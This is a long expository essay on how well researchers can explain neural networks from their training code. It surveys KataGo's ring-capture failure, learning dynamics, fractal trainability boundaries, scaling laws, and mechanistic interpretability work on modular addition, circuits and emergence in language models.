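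Wang and colleagues looked for traces of those steps by comparing the network's activity for two positions that differ by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. In the 26th layer, a few groups of units responded very differently to the two positions, while earlier layers showed no similar contrast. Training on ring positions changed the activity of the same units in a similar way. These results suggest where in the network the mistake arises, but not what the units compute.

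After the Amazon outage, engineers knew which steps had caused it and what to change. The passing trick was almost as easy to fix, because the researchers could use the rules of Go to define when KataGo should not pass and add that condition to the code. They could also describe the ring failure clearly, but they knew of no corresponding part of the network that they could correct, so they tried to remove the failure through training. If they knew how the network evaluates whether a group is safe, they could check whether a repair had corrected that method or only added some exceptions. For now, they have to train another attacker and see whether it wins.

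## What the training code tells us about the network it produces

KataGo's developers had the complete training code and still had to train new networks to find out which repairs worked. One can treat such a training run as a system in its own right. Its state at any moment is the list of weights, and the training code is the rule that changes them step by step. Given the data, the starting weights and the order of the examples, this rule fixes the trained network almost as completely as a Turing machine's table fixes what happens on its tape. (Computers may round numbers slightly differently.)

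Ierusalem and Senin proposed a test of whether people understand neural networks. Suppose someone claims that the best network for some task has 100 layers. We understand neural networks, they wrote, if and only if we can reply that 101 layers would be better. They presumably meant that someone who understood networks would know whether the extra layer helped without training both versions. The test accompanies their claim that people can't always explain what is wrong with a bad architecture.

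### Why full access isn't enough

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) asks why researchers find the learning process so hard to understand when nothing about it is hidden from them. A researcher training a network has the exact rule and the exact starting point, while a meteorologist has only an approximate model of the atmosphere and imprecise measurements. Stein and Raidl attribute the difficulty to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature: sensitivity to starting conditions, feedback, and sensitivity to the environment, which for a network is its training data.

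Their example of sensitivity to starting conditions is the formula *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*), a simple model of how a population's size changes from one generation to the next. Starting from 0.51, it gives 0.53 after ten generations, but starting from 0.52, it gives 0.996. In a network, Stein and Raidl think the exact starting weights matter less than how widely programmers spread them around zero. In experiments by He and colleagues in 2015, one network learned a classification task with one spread and failed to learn it with another. Depth helps explain such failures. If the weights are slightly too small, so that each layer passes on only 70% of the signal, 30 layers reduce it to about 0.002%, leaving almost no signal for the learning rule to use.

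Feedback arises because the change in each weight depends on the other weights. Suppose a network has only two weights in a row, so its output is *w*₁*w*₂*x*. The learning rule changes *w*₁ by an amount proportional to the product of the error, the input and *w*₂. For the same error and input, *w*₁ therefore changes ten times as much if *w*₂ is 1 as if it is 0.1. *w*₂ is also changing, by an amount that depends on *w*₁. With millions of weights, nobody has a usable formula for where each one will end up, so researchers run the training and generalise from the results. Stein and Raidl warn that such experiments are often biased towards what the researchers hoped to show, and that other teams have been unable to reproduce some of the findings.

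The data can have equally surprising effects. In 2017, Koh and Liang altered a single training image too slightly for anyone to see, and the retrained network gave different answers on 16 of 30 test images. The order of the examples matters too. Bengio and colleagues trained a network on squares, circles and equilateral triangles before moving on to more varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The network's final accuracy depended on when they switched.

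Removing these properties would change how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity is irreducible. But people can get better at foreseeing a property's effects without removing it. For example, the calculation about the fading signal also suggests how to keep the signal's strength, which is to make the spread inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs to each unit. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that this rule follows easily from standard statistics. Similarly, Koh and Liang calculated which tiny change to their image would increase the errors, so the effect was predictable with the right method, though not from looking at the picture.

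Even feedback doesn't always rule out an exact solution. Suppose the two-weight network has an input of 1, a target of *s*, and two equal and very small starting weights. If the steps are small enough, its output *u* follows

d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*),

which describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at *s*. In 2014, Saxe and colleagues showed that training a larger network without nonlinear functions can split into independent equations of this sort, one for each pattern in the data, provided that the inputs and starting weights are suitable. Such a network learns strong patterns first. A pattern twice as strong takes a little over half as long.

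Realistic networks are much messier, and Stein and Raidl give good reasons to doubt that anyone will ever have a formula for each weight in them. But they don't show that every coarser description must fail, and they recommend looking for one that works.

### The edge between success and failure

Anyone who trains a network has to choose a learning rate, *η*, which sets the size of each training step. For a single weight *w* with an error of ½*aw*², each step multiplies the weight by 1 − *ηa*. Training therefore converges if *η* is below 2/*a* and diverges if it is above, so the boundary between the two is a single point.

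Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped this boundary for a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 272 weights, whose two layers had separate learning rates. He kept the starting weights and the 272 random training examples fixed, trained the network at each point on a fine grid of the two rates, and coloured the point blue if training converged and red if it diverged. He then zoomed in on the edge between the colours, doubling the magnification about 50 times. New detail kept appearing along the edge over more than ten orders of magnitude, until he reached the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

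He found the same thing with a different nonlinear function, with none at all, with small random batches of data, and with a single training example, and also when he varied the average starting weight and a shared learning rate. The measured fractal dimensions ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, according to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025). A smooth line has a dimension of 1 and a filled area has a dimension of 2. That follow-up study also found fractal-like boundaries in transformers, the attention-based networks behind language models.

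Near such an edge, two learning rates that agree to many decimal places can have opposite results, and the only known way to tell which will succeed is to run the training. This looks like weak emergence in a network whose weights would fit on a page. It happens even in the type of network that Saxe and colleagues solved, which has no nonlinear functions. Their solution doesn't rule it out, because it assumes very small steps and the effect appears when the steps are large. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) shows that adding ripples to a smooth error curve is enough to make the boundary fractal, once the ripples are large enough that the curve no longer bends upwards everywhere. But there was no general theory of when such boundaries appear.

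Other parts of the boundary are easy to predict. If the first layer's learning rate is so low that only the second layer learns, training amounts to linear regression, and mathematicians know exactly when that converges. But practitioners can't just avoid the parts that are hard to predict, because the best settings tend to be close to the boundary.

Some of what happens there does follow a rule. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained networks on all their data at every step and measured how sharply the error curved in its most curved direction. This curvature, the equivalent of *a*, typically rose to about 2/*η* and stayed there. The one-weight calculation predicts that training should diverge if *a* goes any higher, but training didn't diverge. Later research found that this is because the weights start to swing back and forth, which pushes the network towards flatter regions and reduces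 the curvature again. By 2025, Cohen and colleagues could model the averaged path of the weights quite accurately in realistic networks. This path is the sort of intermediate level that Ierusalem and Senin recommended looking for. According to Simon and colleagues, though, nobody has a quantitative explanation of why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

### Predicting the average error

Most people who train networks care less about the path of the weights than about how well the finished network will do, and researchers have become good at predicting this on average. Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 found that the error on new data falls along a smooth curve as networks and datasets grow. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted what is now the standard formula for language models:

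*L* = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*L* is the loss, the network's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of tokens in the training data, and *L*₀ is the loss that no network can avoid, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. Researchers find the other constants by fitting the formula to smaller runs. For language models, *α* is about 1/3 and *β* about 0.3, so multiplying the number of weights by eight halves the second term, and multiplying the amount of text by ten halves the third.

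Suppose a network with 1 billion weights has trained on 20 billion tokens and has a loss of 2.8. In the fit, 1.8 of this is *L*₀, 0.4 comes from the limited size of the network and 0.6 comes from the limited data. A network with 8 billion weights and 200 billion tokens should then reach 1.8 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 2.3. The typical probability that the network assigns to the correct next token should rise from about 6% to 10%. The fit predicts this without the larger run, which takes around 80 times as much computation as the smaller one.

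But the prediction comes from earlier runs, not from the training code. Someone with a new architecture or a new kind of data would have to train several small networks before using the formula. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that we still don't know why the error follows such a curve or what determines the exponents.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) goes some way towards an answer by predicting the exponent for data from two measurements of the text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and the other is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the preceding context gets longer. The formula has no adjustable constants and closely matched results from training two styles of language model on two datasets, TinyStories and WikiText. That is a small sample, and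 the theory covers only cases where the amount of data is the limiting factor. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the general shape of the curve from how often words occur, given some further assumptions, but leaves the values of the exponents to a future theory.

Both explanations start from the language, not the training code. This fits Lindsay's objection that Lillicrap and Kording's 100 lines leave out the data. If the explanations are right, studying the text may be the best way to predict how fast a network improves with more of it.

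### The 101st layer

Applying scaling laws to the question about 100 and 101 layers requires separating a network's depth from its width, the number of units in each layer. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, using about 200 data points from Hoffmann and colleagues' language models. They found that the part of the loss due to limited depth is roughly proportional to 1/depth (the fitted exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3). Their formula matched the measured losses with an average error of 0.4%.

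Going from 100 layers to 101 would therefore reduce the depth term by about 1%. If that term contributes 0.1 to a loss of 2.3, the improvement is 0.001, or 0.04% of the loss, which is about a tenth of the formula's own average error. If the designers also make the layers slightly narrower to keep the number of weights the same, the improvement is smaller still, because the lost width offsets some of the gain from depth. A different set of random starting weights could easily make a larger difference. According to the formula, then, the answer to Ierusalem and Senin's question is that adding a layer hardly matters.

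Liu and colleagues also suggest an explanation for the pattern. In one language model, the middle layers changed the network's internal state by similar, small amounts for 99.6% of tokens, and these changes were smaller in deeper models. Most layers seem to make similar rough corrections whose errors partly cancel out, much as the average of many measurements is more accurate than a single one. They can't rule out other mechanisms, and think that groups of layers may still have different functions.

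In October 2026, Peng, Liu and colleagues, in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, worked out the averaging explicitly for small transformers in which every layer makes its own estimate from the same examples. If *A* is the average squared error of one layer and *C* is the part that the layers have in common, a network with *ℓ* layers has an error of

*C* + (*A* − *C*)/*ℓ*.

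With *A* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.1, for instance, one layer gives 0.5, four give 0.2, 100 give 0.104, and 101 give 0.10396. Adding layers can't remove the errors they all share.

Peng and colleagues tested these networks on a task that required finding the two most relevant examples and averaging their labels. With ordinary attention, the fall in error followed the formula. With linear attention, a simplified form, the error stopped falling after one or two layers, because linear attention can't single out the relevant examples and one layer can already represent nearly everything linear attention can learn about the task. Choosing linear attention would thus be an architectural mistake whose effects and cause the researchers can describe. Ierusalem and Senin claimed only that people can't *always* do this, so a small artificial task doesn't refute them, but it does show that such explanations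 are possible.

### Carrying settings from small networks to large ones

A long-lasting error about depth supports Ierusalem and Senin more directly. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that language models work best when they are about 100 times as wide as deep, and many later designers followed this advice. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the comparison was unfair because the learning rates and other settings became less suitable as networks got deeper, so the deep networks did worse than they should have. People had seen deeper networks do worse and blamed the depth instead of the settings.

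To compare networks of different sizes fairly, researchers need to know how the training settings should change with size. Suppose a unit receives signals from 256 others, and one training step changes each of its weights by the same small amount in the direction that increases the weighted sum of its inputs. A unit with 4,096 inputs has 16 times as many weights, so the same step would change its sum 16 times as much. To compensate, programmers can divide the learning rate for these weights by 16. Yang and colleagues turned such arguments into a set of rules called the maximal update parameterization. In 2022, they showed that people can tune the settings on a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and carry them over to a wide one.

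Making a network deeper requires a further rule. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so 128 layers make 64 times as many contributions as two. Dey and colleagues compensate by dividing each contribution by 64, and they adjust several other settings. With their rules, the best learning rate for a two-layer network was close to the best for 128 layers, a result other researchers had thought impossible. None of the three alternative sets of rules they tested achieved this reliably. When they compared different shapes again, networks only about ten times as wide as they were deep performed close to the best. For models with 1.9 billion weights, their rules saved about 12% of the computation at the best shape and 34% with 179 layers.

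*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends the method to the length of training, the number of examples per step and the separate parts of the network. Like the earlier rules, the extended ones treat a real network as an approximation to an infinitely large one. Simon and colleagues caution that this theory doesn't fully explain why the rules work so well at practical sizes.

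These rules are compatible with Sohl-Dickstein's fractal boundary. Practitioners can use them to find roughly where the good settings for a large network are, which is usually enough, but not to predict which side of the jagged boundary a particular setting will fall on.

### A mechanics of learning?

Simon and his 13 co-authors believe that such results are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call "learning mechanics". They say the main obstacle is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*", since researchers can record every weight and every error during training. Stein and Raidl accept the same facts but think the complexity makes learning opaque. This disagreement is mostly about words, except that Simon and colleagues expect simple laws to emerge for averages and other large-scale quantities, while Stein and Raidl are less hopeful.

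The successes so far support Simon and colleagues, who acknowledge that much is still missing. People still train networks largely with methods found by trial and error, and theory plays little part in everyday practice. The exact solutions apply mostly to networks that are linear in some respect. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they think a theory could solve within a decade, such as predicting the exponents of scaling laws in realistic settings and explaining why some learning rules work better than others.

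They take physics as their model, including the theory of gases, an analogy Lillicrap and Kording rejected. Both positions are reasonable, because a few numbers may be enough to describe the average error of a network that recognises dogs, but they don't describe how it tells a dog from a wolf.

### Which algorithm will the network learn?

Theorists can already predict something about the kind of solution training will produce. In an experiment by Chizat and colleagues, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by a small number, its weights changed a great deal and lined up with those of the three units. When they multiplied it by a large number, the error still fell, but the weights hardly moved. Someone who understands this effect can predict, from the line of training code that sets the multiplier, whether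 the network will develop new internal features or keep roughly those it started with.

The theory doesn't predict what those features will be in a network that plays Go or recognises faces, and a feature doesn't yet have an agreed mathematical definition. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and leave those questions to people who reverse-engineer trained networks. They compare this division of labour to Marr's levels, which suggests that even with a complete theory of training, researchers might have to discover the algorithmic level separately.

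The 50 models of the fly's visual system show that networks with similar errors can work differently. The T4c cells in the three groups of models responded to motion differently, but the groups' average errors were only about 1% apart, so a formula that predicted the error to within 1% would not have distinguished these mechanisms. For similar reasons, a smooth scaling curve doesn't show when a small network will suddenly begin to generalise, or at what size a language model will acquire a particular ability.

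Researchers have therefore partly met Ierusalem and Senin's criterion. For familiar types of language model, they can predict the average error of a larger network fairly well, choose settings that will probably work, and estimate roughly how much an extra layer would help. They can't yet do this for every architecture and task without trial runs, and the exact difference in performance between 100 layers and 101 may depend more on chance than on anything a theory could predict.

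But someone could pass this test completely without understanding the trained network, so Ierusalem and Senin were wrong to write "if and only if". The test is about how performance depends on design. A person could know exactly how often a KataGo with 101 layers would beat one with 100 and still not know that either would lose to an amateur who builds a ring.

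## A small network reverse-engineered on modular addition

The expression (a + b) mod 113 is the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. A programmer can write it in a few seconds. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to compute the same function, then worked out from its weights which algorithm it had learned.

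Both numbers run from 0 to 112, so there are 12,769 possible sums. The network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads (parts that combine information from different places in the input), 512 hidden units and more than 225,000 weights. For each sum, it scored every answer from 0 to 112, and the highest-scoring answer counted as its choice. The researchers trained it on 30% of the sums and kept the rest for testing. They also used weight decay, which keeps pulling every weight towards zero, so a weight stays large only if it helps reduce the error.

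After training, the network answered almost every sum correctly, so a person could predict its answers from the line of code. But the line doesn't describe how the network reaches them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too. The line of code is only behaviourally faithful.

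### A late improvement

The network had memorised its training sums after about 1,400 passes through them. Its accuracy on the other sums stayed low for thousands more passes, then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking", and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. Anyone who tested the network after 5,000 passes would have had good reason to think it could only memorise, even though it later generalised with the same code, data and settings.

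### Adding with angles

Nanda and colleagues noticed that the network's weights and activity rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They traced these waves to an algorithm that treats numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock face.

The numbers modulo 113 can be placed on a circle with 113 positions. Adding 1 can mean moving one position round the circle, or 14. This step size is the frequency, *k*. With *k* = 14, the number 100 is 1,400 positions from the start, which is 12 full turns and 44 positions. The number 50 is 700 positions from the start, which is six full turns and 22 positions. Adding the two angles, 44 and 22 positions, gives 66. The correct sum modulo 113 is 37. It is 518 positions from the start, which is four full turns and 66 positions, so it is in the same place.

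The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and adds angles using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*
sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

These require multiplying one input by another, which a unit that only adds up weighted inputs can't do directly. An attention head can do so because it multiplies a signal by a number that depends on the inputs. Two of the four heads did this, while the other two mainly made the signals stronger.

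For each possible answer *c*, the last set of weights then computes

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).

If *c* is the correct answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1, its maximum.

A single frequency would leave very little margin. With *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too high is 112 positions further round, just one short of a full turn. Its cosine is 0.998, so a little noise could make the network choose it. The network therefore adds up the cosines for five frequencies. If all five count equally, some of the scores for 100 + 50 are:

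| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The waves reinforce one another only at the right answer. The next-highest scores are barely half as large and belong to the answers 16 away from it, such as 53.

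### Testing the account

Regular waves alone would be weak evidence, because Jonas and Kording also found rhythms in the microprocessor, and those were by-products. But Nanda and colleagues could check whether their formula matched what the network computed, and what happened when they interfered with the network.

The network produces about 1.4 million scores, 113 for each sum. The formula, with one adjustable strength for each of the five frequencies, accounted for 95% of the variation in these scores. The researchers then replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple expressions in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The error rose by only 3%, and the accuracy didn't change.

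Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the error, but removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Lindsay proposed this kind of test for neuroscience's methods.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, learned the same algorithm. Each used only three or four frequencies, and these varied between networks. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, for example.

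The account leaves 5% of the variation in the scores unexplained, and 79 of the hidden units didn't fit the simple expressions well. Still, it passes most of the usual tests of understanding. Someone who knows it can explain why the network gives 37 the highest score, predict which wrong answers would score close to the right one if a frequency were missing, and build another network that works the same way.

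### What happened during the delay

Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could measure how much the network had relied on it at earlier stages of training. They recorded how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training sums with those frequencies removed.

During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the sums and did not use the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000, it relied increasingly on the frequencies, even for sums it had memorised, while its test results hardly changed. Weight decay removed the memorised answers only after that, and test accuracy rose sharply. Networks without weight decay or a similar restraint never generalised.

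The test results thus jump during training, although the frequencies change gradually. The frequencies are the sort of intermediate level that Ierusalem and Senin had in mind. Tracking them makes the jump much less surprising, but only in hindsight, because the measures depend on knowing the finished algorithm. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't have predicted when the jump would come.

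*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that the algorithm can be present even in networks that never generalise. Its experiments used networks without attention. Some were trained on so many wrong answers that they got only 0.40% of sums right. The researchers extracted the timing of the waves from these networks' weights and built idealised networks with the same timing, which got 95.8% right. Some of that accuracy may come from the idealised design, since the researchers knew what a working solution looks like. Even so, the original networks' weights contained information that did not show in their behaviour.

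### Where the algorithm came from

The training code presumably included the expression (a + b) mod 113, to generate the right answers, but it contained no circles, sines or list of frequencies. The code and the data also don't determine which frequencies a network will use, because those varied with the random starting weights.

This network now has the kind of compact description that Lillicrap and Kording found missing, and it is shorter than the training code. They could fairly reply that modular addition is closer to tic-tac-toe than to recognising dogs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who are more hopeful, conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of any network that generalises, and argue that research of this kind would otherwise be intractable. One success on a task as simple as modular addition only weakly supports their conjecture.

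The researchers were also lucky, as Seung was with the fly's visual system, because mathematicians had known the trigonometric identities for centuries. Someone who had never heard of them might have needed a long time to understand the waves.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an account of how training produces the algorithm that two-layer networks end up using. If the account is right, a person could in principle derive the algorithm from the training code and the task. But it came three years after Nanda and colleagues had found such an algorithm by reverse-engineering a trained network.

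### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that very similar networks can solve the same task with a different algorithm. They trained networks to add numbers modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention learned the method just described, which the paper calls the Clock. In others, the researchers fixed the attention so that it couldn't vary with the input. These networks also placed the numbers on circles, but then used a method called the Pizza.

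The Pizza algorithm can be illustrated on a clock face. It finds the point halfway between two hours, inside the circle, rather than adding their angles. For 1 and 3, this midpoint is in the direction of 2. For 12 and 4, it is also in the direction of 2, but closer to the centre. For 10 and 6, it is in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and all three midpoints are on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to find which line is nearest to the midpoint. It can do this using absolute values, which ordinary units compute easily, without any multiplication.

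The method fails for hours that face each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The network compensates with several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one are not on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% when they left it three.

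In a Pizza network, the score of the right answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are, because that distance determines how close their midpoint is to the centre. The score should not depend on this distance in a Clock network, so the scores can distinguish the two algorithms. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish them, because both kinds of network reach 100%.

A formula can also fit a network's scores fairly well when it describes the wrong algorithm. With one circle left in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores, but the Clock formula still accounted for 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that, in artificial data, formulas for either algorithm explained 81% of the variation produced by the other. A researcher who knew only one of the algorithms might take such a figure as a sign that the formula was partly right.

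Zhong and colleagues also adjusted how much the attention varied with the input. As they increased this variation, networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed more of it to switch. So a setting in the training code can help predict which of the two algorithms a network will learn, once someone has discovered both by examining finished networks.

Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and about a tenth of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Some of the others used a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these solutions for later.

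How different the algorithms are depends on the level of description. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) reports a claim by McCracken and colleagues that networks with and without attention all carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. In the networks, each frequency similarly rules out some answers, and together the frequencies leave only one. At that level the Clock and the Pizza may be the same algorithm, but an engineer repairing a network would still need to know which one it used.

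Networks can solve even a very simple task in different ways. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 networks that had learned to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s. All were 100% accurate, but the smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen networks and four units in one.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

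Researchers who explain a network by its main algorithm usually leave some parts unexplained, like the 79 hidden units. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find out how much these parts matter. They tried to prove that a network is accurate, and used the length of the proof to measure how well they understood the network.

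They trained 151 one-layer transformers on an even simpler task, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers were right 99.92% of the time on average. The attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. If the largest number is 20 and the next largest is 17, the head gives the 20 about 40 times as much attention.

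One can prove the accuracy without knowing any of this by running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which takes about 140 trillion operations. The researchers shortened the proof by showing that they only had to check inputs with at most three different numbers. If the network gives the right output when each smaller number is the only distraction, it also does so when several are mixed. That proof took about 34 million operations but guaranteed only 95% accuracy. Still shorter proofs used the rest of the explanation, for instance by treating all sufficiently small numbers alike and assuming the worst case for them. The best of these took about 2 million operations and guaranteed 70%.

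Shorter proofs needed more understanding, and among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful description gave a better guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using this method to grade other explanations because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

The gap between 70% and 99.92% comes largely from small irregularities in the weights. These mostly cancel out in the real network, but Gross and colleagues didn't know why, so a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. The error this assumption allows for grows much larger as each set of weights feeds into the next. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation for the cancellation.

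If this is right, Ierusalem and Senin's demand that a description leave no emergence is too strict even for networks whose algorithm is perfectly clear. Someone who knows the algorithm would expect the network to do well, but could not deduce exactly how well without doing most of the computation. A less demanding standard would consider typical behaviour instead of the worst case. Gross and colleagues suggest this for future work, and ARC's count of surprise in bits is one such standard.

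### Tens of thousands of explanations

The demand also seems to assume that there is one right description. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation of certain types. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computed "one but not both", a function that a single logistic regression unit can't compute.

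The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give all the right answers after everything else has been removed, and found 85. Then they looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates such as AND and OR. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two logical formulas for the function and searched for places in the network where the intermediate steps could be. Both formulas fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

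Two formulas can compete when they give the same outputs through different intermediate steps. For example, "one but not both" can be written as "at least one, and not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the typical number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Keeping only the simplest interpretations still left more than one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

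These networks are extremely small, and an explanation of a function with only four possible inputs has few chances to fail. The account of modular addition had to fit 12,769 sums. But the problem seems to persist in larger networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different but interchangeable circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that such alternatives are common when a language model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident.

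Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that several explanations of a network can all work. It may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but make the same predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that a network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its internal structure. If they are right, the tests that Méloux and colleagues applied are too weak to identify it, and a description could pass all of them and still be wrong about how the network works.

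### When any algorithm fits

Many of these tests rely on swapping parts of a network's activity. Suppose researchers think some part of the modular-addition network holds the angle of *a* + *b*. They can run the network on 100 + 50, but replace that part's activity with its activity from a run on 20 + 30. If they are right, the network should now answer 50 rather than 37. When every such swap has the predicted effect, researchers say the network implements the algorithm.

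To make a swap, researchers need a map from the network's activity to the quantities in the algorithm. Most use linear maps, which are weighted sums. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, *any* network fits *any* algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs leave the network in different internal states. A flexible enough map can then recover the input from the state and do the algorithm's computation itself, so the network only has to preserve the input.

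The same result held for language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. An untrained model can't do this, but with flexible maps it passed every swapping test for an algorithm that can. As training went on, simpler maps were enough to pass, which suggests that the simplicity of the map reflects something real about the network.

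Restricting researchers to linear maps avoids the problem, but there is evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. The strict definition of a fit is also all-or-nothing, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that this makes it hard to assess partial explanations, such as one that accounts for 95% of a network's scores.

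This result is a problem for Ierusalem and Senin, because a complicated enough map could connect a network to an algorithm with nothing unexpected arising between the two levels, and we would still understand nothing about the network. Their requirement therefore has to limit the map's complexity, which is again a form of compactness. The explanation of the modular-addition network meets such a limit because it uses only weighted sums and five frequencies. It also doesn't fit every network, since it would have been false of this same one during the first 1,400 passes, when different weights did equally well on the training sums without those frequencies.

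## Large language models

The training code for the network that learned modular addition contained the rule for its single task. A large language model has billions or even trillions of weights, and its training code sets one very general task of predicting the next token of a text. The code contains nothing about arithmetic, rhyme or medicine, but the finished models can add numbers, write couplets and suggest what a doctor should ask a patient. People often call such abilities emergent, though they mean different things by the word.

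### What "emergent" has meant

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one example, three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

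In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose each sum has a three-digit answer, a model gets each digit right with the same probability, and the answer counts only if all three digits are right. Digit accuracies of 21.5%, 43% and 93% would produce scores of about 1%, 8% and 80%. The whole-answer score rises by about 6 percentage points per doubling in model size at first and 19 later, which looks like a sudden acceleration, while digit accuracy rises by 19 points per doubling at first and 13 later.

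The reply didn't settle the matter. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) describes later work by Du and colleagues, who found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their average prediction error fell below a threshold, even when scored on a smooth metric. Lu and colleagues argued instead that the supposedly new abilities come from larger models making better use of examples in the prompt. The dispute was about whether people could have forecast the large model's score. A good forecast, like the scaling laws, would not have shown them how the model adds.

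Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that emergence requires a new, shorter description of a system that still predicts what it will do and lets people ignore the details underneath. Fluid dynamics is such a description, because it predicts how water flows without following individual molecules. A sudden or surprising improvement is not enough. A half-finished program may start working when someone adds the last missing part, and they see no emergence in that. To show that a language model's ability is emergent, researchers would have to look inside the network and find a few variables that predict its behaviour without reference to individual weights.

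They think this is harder for language models than for fluids. A fluid consists of a huge number of nearly identical parts that follow simple rules, whereas training adjusts each part of a network separately to absorb knowledge from text. In the extreme case, the network would have an internal detail for every detail in the world, and no shorter description of the network would exist. Lillicrap and Kording reject the analogy with gases for a similar reason.

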